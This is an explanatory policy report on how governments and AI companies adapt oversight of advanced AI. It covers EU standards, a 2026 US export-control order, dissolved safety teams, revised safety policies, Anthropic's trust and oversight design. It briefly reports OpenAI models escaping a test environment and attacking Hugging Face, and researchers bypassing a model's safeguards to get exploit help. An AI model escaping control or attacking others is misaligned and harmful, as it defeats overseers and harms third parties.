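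California legislators anticipated the problem in SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models that took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold is $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's, and likewise counts fine-tuning but not computation during use. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess every year whether the law's main definitions still fit the technology. This review makes outdated definitions harder to overlook, but the department can only recommend changes. The legislature still has to pass them, which is the slowest step.

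### How Europe makes a technical standard

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and keep the systems accurate, but it doesn't specify how. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. A company that follows a standard the EU has officially recognized is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the company doesn't comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

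The process begins when the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two organizations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, to write standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has experts from more than 20 countries, including people from large and small companies, universities, consumer groups and charities. The experts write drafts and debate them until they broadly agree. National bodies then put the drafts out for public comment and vote on them. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard gives a company legal protection only after that citation.

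The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a progress presentation to member states. The EU published the final Act only in July 2024, so the experts spent more than a year writing standards for a law that was still changing. In April 2025 CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would continue into 2026. The Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026. By September 2025 the committee expected to deliver the first standards in the second half of 2026, more than three years after the original request.

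The presentation attributes the delays to technical difficulty, the time needed for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith, who writes about AI standards, adds that the EU was asking for standards in areas where nobody had established good practice. He also notes that earlier EU standards were late, so delays aren't unique to AI. AI does make them worse, because a committee can usually write down existing engineering practice, but for some of these topics it had to work out what good practice should be.

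CEN and CENELEC eventually shortened the process by having small groups finish some delayed drafts and making the public enquiry the final step. The law firm CMS reports that the two bodies called these measures exceptional and temporary, and that critics thought a smaller drafting circle would weaken consensus. If people accept the resulting standards, some of the earlier consultation was probably unnecessary, but if they don't, later disputes will use up the time saved.

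The late standards then delayed the law. The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk duties only once standards and other support were available, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from Europe's trade union confederation. It also proposed latest possible dates, and legislators made those the actual start dates. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports. The duties for stand-alone systems slipped by 16 months, exactly as long as the committee's deadline had. (Late standards weren't the only cause. The amending law also mentions that member states were slow to set up their own authorities.)

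Legislators were right to prefer fixed dates. Companies that will have to obey the high-risk rules also send experts to the committee. If the duties had started only when the standards were ready, anyone who wanted a delay would have had a reason to keep objecting to the drafts. I don't know of evidence that companies did this, but a law shouldn't reward it.

None of this delayed the rules for frontier models, because the standards cover high-risk uses and frontier models come under the code of practice instead. The EU could produce that code in nine months partly because signing it was optional and it didn't offer the legal protection of an official standard.

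### What slow agreement is good for

The EU's highest court held in 2016 that recognized standards form part of EU law, even though private organizations write them. This is a good reason to be careful about who takes part in writing them. Three experts from large companies could perhaps write a competent standard in a month, but they would in effect be writing law for their competitors and for the people whose job or loan applications AI systems assess.

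Consultation can also prevent later delays. For example, a court voided a safety directive that the offshore drilling regulator MMS had issued without consultation. Companies also need time to use a standard. A firm that spends three years developing diagnostic software for hospitals can't redesign it every quarter, and a customer can't compare two products if their makers followed different versions of the standard.

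These arguments are strongest for rules that go out of date slowly, such as a duty to keep records of what a system did, and weakest for fixed lists of tests or attacks. The standards the Commission requested cover both record-keeping and cybersecurity, and the same procedure is unlikely to suit both.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organization should manage its use of AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. It is popular partly because it is general enough for almost any organization. Adopting it might have saved Europe some time, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions didn't match the quality management that the AI Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard. ISO normally reviews its standards only every five years, which is reasonable for a management standard but would be much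 too slow for one about testing frontier models.

NIST has tried to speed up the early stage of writing standards. In 2025 it started a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with public comments and then gives to a standards organization. Its first topics included how to test AI systems and how to document models and datasets. Within months it had outlines ready for comment, whereas a committee can take that long to decide what a standard should cover.

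Comparing the speed of a zero draft with JTC 21's is a little unfair, because experts from many countries still have to agree on the text before it becomes a standard, and that takes most of the time. I expect AI tools that write drafts to help less than people hope, since a committee could have a polished draft within hours and still need two years to agree on it.

### An order that took effect within hours

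A state can act quickly when it doesn't need anyone's agreement. On 2 June 2026, for example, US President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The review could last up to 30 days, and the order expressly did not create a licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's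 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the government avoided the usual delay by using export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. Under these rules, Commerce can "inform" a single company that it needs a license, and the requirement applies immediately. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Congress had passed the law behind the controls in 2018 with other products in mind, so the government didn't have to wait for new legislation. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, this was conversion, the use of existing rules for a new purpose.

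The old export rules fit the new purpose badly. Fable's users send it questions and get answers, but they never receive the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as an export is a considerable stretch. Commerce had long classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also applied to every foreigner, although it cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a short list of countries. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

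The government hasn't published the facts needed to judge whether the order was justified. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described this as enabling a cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official called the controls a last resort, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

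Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they are right, the order prevented very little harm. It did lead Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

The most serious problem with the government's speed was that nobody could check its reasoning. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Other developers therefore couldn't tell what would lead to the same order against them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which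 was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another matter. A customer sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted it a week later. It is very hard for a court to review a measure that begins and ends within 18 days.

Acting first still has advantages. If the danger had been as serious as Sacks claimed, waiting eight months for an amendment would have been absurd. The order was also easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended for decisions made in ignorance. The government made what may have been a mistake on 12 June and undid it on 30 June, whereas a badly chosen threshold in a statute might last for years.

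But the order's effects outlasted it. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now treat the voluntary review as compulsory because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but its argument is persuasive, because a company doesn't need a legal duty to ask permission if it believes the government will otherwise switch off its product.

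In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the unpublished framework for these reviews covered and whether companies could share models with foreign governments. Officials can easily revise an unpublished framework because they don't have to announce the changes. But a developer can't plan around it, and a court or legislature can't easily tell whether officials followed it.

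The critics mostly object to the procedure rather than the power. Anthropic wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress would let presidents restrict a model temporarily if they disclose the decision and courts can review it. Such a law would be slow to pass, but using it could be nearly as fast as the June letter.

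### Response times compared

Most of these times are counted from the first formal step, such as a proposal or a request, so they exclude the time officials took to notice that they needed to act. The starting point makes a large difference for general-purpose AI. The EU's rules for these models became enforceable 63 months after it proposed the Act but 44 months after the release of ChatGPT, which is arguably the fairer measure of its response. Revisions also tend to take longer when more people have to agree, and this explains more of the pattern than the technical difficulty of the rule does.

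| Response | Months |
|---|---|
| US export controls, from release of the models to the order | 0.1 |
| US export controls, from the order to its removal | 0.6 |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models, from consultation to publication | 3 |
| EU investigations, from new powers to the reported plan to use them | 4 |
| Change to the EU compute threshold, from draft to effect (not yet used) | 4–7 |
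| EU amendments of 2026, from proposal to force | 8 |
| EU code of practice, from first meeting to final text | 9 |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to effect | 12 |
| EU standards for high-risk AI, from request to first delivery (projected) | 38–43 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to force | 39 |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI, from release of ChatGPT to enforcement | 44 |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, from proposal to effect | 79 |

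## What becomes of safety teams and safety rules inside AI companies?

An AI company can change its safety arrangements faster than most governments can, because it doesn't need a vote or a public consultation. Anthropic issued eight versions of its main safety policy between September 2023 and May 2026, about one every four and a half months. OpenAI dissolved one safety team ten months after announcing it. Critics complain that these companies drop safety measures once the measures become expensive, and then describe this as learning. Few complain that the companies adapt too slowly.

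### A team is easier to end than an organization

Organizational ecologists study stand-alone organizations, such as newspapers, breweries and agencies. A team inside a company has no legal identity or income of its own. Executives can dissolve it quickly, and its members may keep doing the same work for the same employer under another manager. Findings about how an organization's age affects its risk of closing therefore don't apply directly to these teams.

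A safety team depends on executives for staff and computing power, much as a public agency depends on politicians. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians close an agency once it has caused enough visible trouble. A safety team causes visible trouble whenever it delays a product, but nobody sees the disasters it prevents. If executives judge safety teams the same way, a team raises its risk of being closed by doing its job well, though this hasn't been tested on AI companies.

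Insulation also matters inside companies. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, examined OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff that reviews evidence of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's leaders chose its members, who rotated every year and had no protection against removal. The board could overrule the chief executive on safety, but it relied for information on groups that the chief executive controlled. (Caputo wanted to give such groups some of the protections that independent agencies have.)

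A safety team inside an AI company has no legal basis that we can check, so we classify its ending by what happened to its staff, mandate and power.

### OpenAI's teams

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Other research groups absorbed the team's work, according to the timeline in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). OpenAI described this as integrating the work more deeply into its research. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic to do similar research, so some of the team's expertise moved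 to a competitor.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. The team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other groups. As he left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

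OpenAI's Mission Alignment team may not belong on this list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team was meant to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams in early 2026. Ropek (2026), in TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, wrote that the team worked on keeping AI systems safe and trustworthy. But another version of that report, which Ftrain quotes, says the team explained the mission to staff and the public. If that version is right, disbanding the team removed very little oversight. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, describes the breakup as part of a wider effort to spread safety and mission work across the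 company.

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to find out whether its models could cause catastrophes and to design ways of preventing them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin that the team still existed (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which different people lead the work on biological and cyber risks. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI answered that all these leaders report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. That partly meets the objection, because Jain can compare the risks, though she may not have a team whose main job is to do so.

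The staff and tasks carried over, but whether the staff kept their power is an open question. The change came at a bad time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures that summer of the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, a former leader of safety teams, and Achiam. An unnamed source told Axios that the wider executive exits were an overdue removal of weak leaders. Even if that is true of some of them, new managers had to learn their jobs just as the models became more dangerous.

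OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when it became an independent committee with the authority to delay a release. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's authority a condition of accepting OpenAI's new corporate structure. OpenAI's managers can't dissolve the committee as they could a research team.

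| Body | Dates | Staff | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 – May 2024 | Leaders left, others moved | Spread across research groups |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Leader left, others moved | Spread across several teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 – early 2026 | All seven moved | Spread across the company |
| Preparedness | October 2023 – July 2026 (OpenAI disputes the ending) | Moved or stayed | Divided by subject under one head |
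| Board safety committee | Since May 2024 | Altman left in September 2024 | Kept, with outside legal backing |

OpenAI's Superalignment, Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams operated for a combined total of about five years. That gives a rate of 60 endings per hundred team-years if all three are counted as having ended, or about 40 if only the two endings that OpenAI accepts are counted. Lewis's rate for US federal agencies was 3.9. These teams are well known partly because they ended, which probably exaggerates the difference, but surely doesn't explain all of it.

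### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. It had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 left about seven. Microsoft eliminated the rest in March 2023, the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported at the time. In a recording they obtained, an executive told the team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules, but lost the people who had helped product teams follow them.

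The Information reported that Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said those employees would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

Companies that disperse safety staff this way argue that the staff have more influence when they sit beside the engineers. This is partly right, because a separate team may hear about a design only when it is too late to change it. But an employee whose manager is responsible for launching a product will find it hard to argue against the launch. Environmental staff at the offshore drilling regulator MMS had a similar difficulty.

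When a government closes an agency, another body usually takes over its work, and the head of that body is responsible for it. After a company disperses a safety team, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for the team's work. Some of these cases therefore fall between replacing a team and ending it without a successor, and outsiders rarely learn enough to tell which description fits better.

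### The rules Anthropic rewrote

Written policies leave a better record than teams because companies publish them with dates. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

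The second version, in October 2024, kept the basic commitment, as did two smaller revisions in 2025. One of these took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model under its stricter "ASL-3" protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, pointed out that the revision had loosened the security standard just before it applied. The standard no longer required protection against theft of the model by employees who already had access to the systems that process it.

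The third version, in February 2026, was a much larger change. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In place of the pause, it promised to publish safety goals, and risk reports every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside reviewers. Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's version list shows three more revisions within about three months.

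Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for the February change. One was that the early rules fitted badly, because the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than the company expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. This is believable because Anthropic had acknowledged in late 2025 that its tests might soon be unable to rule out the next level of danger, and a rule is hard to apply when nobody can tell whether a model has triggered it.

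The other reason was that rivals and governments hadn't followed. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently doubted that any company could slow down alone without regulation.

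These reasons support different changes. Anthropic could have responded to ambiguous thresholds by writing clearer ones, or by pausing whenever the tests were inconclusive, while keeping its commitment to pause. Only the argument about rivals supports removing that commitment. Anthropic had already considered rivals in 2023, when the first version of the policy allowed a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. By 2026 the company treated ordinary competition as a sufficient reason. It had learned that neither an industry consensus nor strong regulation had arrived, which is real evidence about how much keeping the promise would disadvantage Anthropic against rivals, but not about how dangerous the models were.

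### Critics of the change

According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had simply broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. They could argue that a promise to pause is useful only when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and that competition provides that reason, so a promise kept only until competition intensifies commits the company to very little.

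In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself calls dangerous, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed it, including campaigners for a halt to AI development and the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon, who wants development to go faster. People with such different aims can agree that a company's conduct doesn't match its words and still disagree about what it should do instead.

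"Quietly" is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced on its website and explained to Time. It suits the May 2025 revision better.

The dispute depends largely on what a lone pause would achieve. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival and paused for six while its rivals carried on, the world would get equally capable models about three months later, from a developer that might take less care. In that case, the company's argument is strong. It is weaker if a pause would alarm governments into acting or persuade rivals to pause too. Nobody knows how likely either response is, and because of Anthropic's decision, nobody will find out from a pause by the company unless its leaders decide that the new conditions apply.

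### When OpenAI's rule began to bind

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI simplified its risk levels to two, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly. This made some of its promises depend on what its competitors did, ten months before Anthropic made a similar change.

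Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model with High capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with Critical capabilities also requires safeguards during development. One such capability in cybersecurity is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and the board's committee oversees the decisions.

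On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, would reach the Critical level. Without waiting for proof, it slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model, and judged its safeguards sufficient after several weeks of delays.

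OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further costs, which were partly a response to the Hugging Face attack. The company stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began to monitor models' internal activity during training and testing, so that staff would get an alert within 30 minutes of concerning behavior. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. (Some coverage wrongly implied that monitoring takes up a fifth of all OpenAI's computing.)

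This is the best evidence against the view that companies always abandon a safety rule when it starts to constrain them. A leading developer slowed down by itself during a race and told its competitors. But a two-week pause sacrifices little. On AISI's five-month trend, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about 7 percent in that time. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. And its precautions had already failed once, because it hadn't been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had underestimated the model.

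OpenAI then began to rewrite the framework because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

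### Can a trust hold a company to its purpose?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to build a check that managers can't dissolve. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design it, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trust holds a special class of stock that elects one of Anthropic's five directors at first and a majority later. Its five trustees have the same purpose as the company, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms, and choose their own successors after consulting the company. They can request information and receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

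Anthropic's trust can't veto the release of a model. The company's filing for its share sale states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to rely on the directors they had chosen, who could overrule or replace the executives.

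Even this indirect power has been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven board seats in early October 2026, four of them filled by the trust. One of those four had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors from the trust and three others, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, able to break most ties. The trust had filled its fourth seat only in mid-April, so by this count its directors had outnumbered the others for a few weeks at most. They did not yet have a majority in February, when the company dropped the pause. The trust's failure to prevent that change is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with a working majority, although leaving a decisive seat empty for at least four months is not a good sign.

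The designers also allowed the trust to be amended. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees and stockholders could change it together, and so could the trustees and directors until the trust could elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, with the required share rising over time. Morley and his co-authors call this last route a failsafe against the trustees. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, described it as a way for investors to remove the trust as soon as it became inconvenient.

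The share sale changed who might be able to amend the trust by supermajority vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders now holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, though not on the trust's directors. If that share counted in a supermajority vote to amend the trust, outside investors could never reach the threshold without the founders. The founders would need a third of the remaining votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, or 70 percent of them to reach an 85 percent threshold. The trust would be safer from investors but more dependent on the founders, who include the chief executive it is supposed to check.

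Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the trust's share has no expiry date, while the founders' share disappears 90 days after fewer than three of them remain in their holding company. The trust could therefore outlast the founders' control. In the meantime, formal powers may count for less than staff loyalty and investors' money. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told the Associated Press that she expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

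### Telling adaptation from weakening

Some early fears will prove exaggerated, so a company that never loosened a safety rule would be ignoring evidence. The direction of a change therefore can't settle whether the company adapted or gave in to pressure. It helps to know what the company had learned about the danger, rather than about the burden of following the rule, and whether that supports the particular change. It also matters whether the old rule was about to restrict what the company could do, and whether any test result could still stop a release under the new one.

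The timing of a policy revision is useful evidence but easy to overrate. If a company releases a major model every three months and revises its policy on random dates, about 9 percent of revisions will fall within the eight days before a release, so a revision that does deserves suspicion. But the dates aren't random. Staff often discover a rule's faults when they first try to apply it, so an honest correction might arrive in the same week as a convenient one. Telling them apart requires examining the reasons the company gives.

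| Change | New evidence about the danger? | Old rule about to bind? | Can a result still stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: fewer levels, clause on rivals | Little | Not visibly | Yes, unless OpenAI invokes the clause |
| Anthropic, May 2025: some insiders excluded | None apparent | Yes, within days | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026: pause removed | Some, about unclear thresholds | Probably soon | Only if its leaders judge that the conditions apply |
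| OpenAI, August 2026: more monitoring, training paused | Yes, an attack and new test results | Already binding | Yes, at OpenAI's discretion |

By this test, OpenAI adapted in August 2026, and Anthropic weakened its security standard slightly in May 2025. Anthropic's removal of the pause was also mostly a weakening. The company had good evidence that its thresholds needed work, but instead of only clarifying them, it dropped a commitment that clearer thresholds would have made more demanding. Someone who accepts the argument about rivals could coherently reply that the weakening was justified, but they would be conceding that voluntary rules can't restrain a company whose competitors don't share them.

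OpenAI's next framework will be a harder case, because the company is writing it after a model has reached the highest level in the old one. If the new version moves the Critical threshold above Astra's abilities, OpenAI should justify the change by something it learned about the danger of such models, and not only by the fact that it has already released one.

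## How should oversight bodies be designed for a fast-changing technology?

Nobody outside Anthropic could stop it from changing its safety policy, so it could issue eight versions in under three years and also drop its promise to pause. The EU's AI Act is harder to weaken but slower to update. Designers of oversight bodies face this trade-off because bad officials can use a procedure meant for quick updates to weaken the body.

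People have proposed at least five ways to design an oversight body for a fast-changing technology. A legislature can make the body hard to close, or make it expire unless somebody renews it. It can keep the body's purpose fixed and schedule revisions of everything else. It can give several bodies overlapping work. Or it can accept that the body will probably close one day and arrange for its work to continue elsewhere.

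### Building a body to last

The US Federal Reserve is a good example of an insulated body, one that the law shields from politicians. As Caputo points out, it pays its costs from interest on government securities, and its governors serve staggered 14-year terms. With seven governors, one term ends every two years, so a president normally fills only two seats in a four-year term unless a governor leaves early.

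The best evidence for this design is Lewis's finding that insulated US agencies outlast others, which concerns survival and not performance.

Caputo would bring similar protections inside AI companies. The board would have to ratify appointments to a safety unit such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI only had to consult its board on these appointments. Managers couldn't freely remove the unit's members, and the unit would have funding that didn't depend on the company's growth, so that staff who stood up to the chief executive wouldn't be risking their livelihoods.

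Funding a safety unit is harder than it sounds. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, which is a fixed amount. If a company's computing power triples every year while its safety unit's allocation stays the same, the unit's share falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent after one year and about 2 percent after two, even though the company has kept its promise. A fixed share of whatever computing power the company has at the time would solve that problem, but it would also give the unit a stake in the company's growth, which Caputo wanted to avoid.

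Caputo accepts that insulated units would slow decisions and that companies would still need outside regulation. Caputo also noted in 2024 that American law was turning against independent agencies. That trend rests on the president's constitutional powers, which a company's chief executive doesn't have, so insulated units may now be easier to build inside a company than inside the US government.

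Putting an oversight body in statute protects it less than people tend to assume, because a statute can create an office without making the person who runs it independent. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for statute, starting from President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded in its first week. In June 2026 a draft bill in Congress would have written the US testing center into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But a July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would put much of federal AI oversight under an Under Secretary of Commerce appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could issue or withhold an emergency order against a model regardless of the Under Secretary's view.

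Insulating an oversight body from outside pressure does the most harm when the body is wrong, because a ten-year term protects a director who believes in outdated tests as much as one who is right.

### Building a body to expire

A sunset clause ends a body unless legislators vote to keep it. Texas has run the best-known version since 1977. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 bodies due for review over 12 years, which is also the usual length of a renewal. Each agency first evaluates itself. The commission's staff then examine it, starting with whether the state still needs it, and publish a report. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on recommendations, and the legislature decides. An agency that isn't renewed has up to a year to wind down, unless its functions move to another agency.

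Sunset review closes fewer agencies than its name suggests. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977, with 42 agencies and programs abolished outright and another 54 abolished and transferred or merged. If each abolition came from a separate review, about 16 percent of reviews ended an agency or program. Spread over a 12-year cycle, that is roughly 1.4 percent a year, well below the 3.9 percent that Lewis found among US federal agencies. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different definitions and Texas can close agencies between reviews, but the threat of expiry clearly hasn't produced an unusual number of closures.

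Texas's sunset process has probably produced reform. Since 2001, legislators have enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations. A review in 2018 and 2019 led them to cut the types of alcohol license and permit from 75 to 36. The underlying laws had hardly changed since 1935, even though the sunset process had been running for four decades. These figures come from the commission, and they don't show how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

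The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in the early 2000s for a similar process covering most federal agencies. It noted that roughly 10 percent of US business establishments close each year, and complained that agencies can survive indefinitely without performing well. Lewis's figures suggest the complaint is exaggerated, but James and colleagues' British evidence supports part of it, since agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than others. Congress has never adopted the idea, though it had strong support from both parties in the late 1970s.

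Critics in Texas object that renewal dates attract lobbyists. Lobbyists can try to add other provisions to a bill that has to pass, and the Texas Public Policy Foundation complains that special interests have used sunset bills to enlarge government. Texas Policy Research's *Understanding the Sunset Advisory Commission in Texas* makes a related complaint, that legislators merge weak agencies instead of abolishing them. Both groups want smaller government, but lobbying over renewal bills could just as easily weaken a regulator. If an AI testing body needed a vote to survive, developers could offer to support its renewal in return for narrower powers, and its director would know this when deciding whether to publish an embarrassing result.

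Legislators can also fail to pass a renewal that most of them want. In 2017 the governor of Texas had to call a special session, mainly to renew several agencies, according to the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *The Texas Sunset Review Process*.

The risk of closure grows with the number of renewals a body needs. If each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing, a body renewed every five years has an 81 percent chance of surviving a decade, while one renewed every two years has a 59 percent chance. Shortening the cycle to match the pace of AI would therefore seriously increase the risk of closure, and the legislature could order more frequent reviews without adding that risk.

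An expiry date makes more sense for an emergency order than for an agency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model as soon as it appeared to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, without warning the developer if there was no time. That provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 had no such limits and ended after 18 days only because the government chose to end it.

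### Keeping the core and revising the rest

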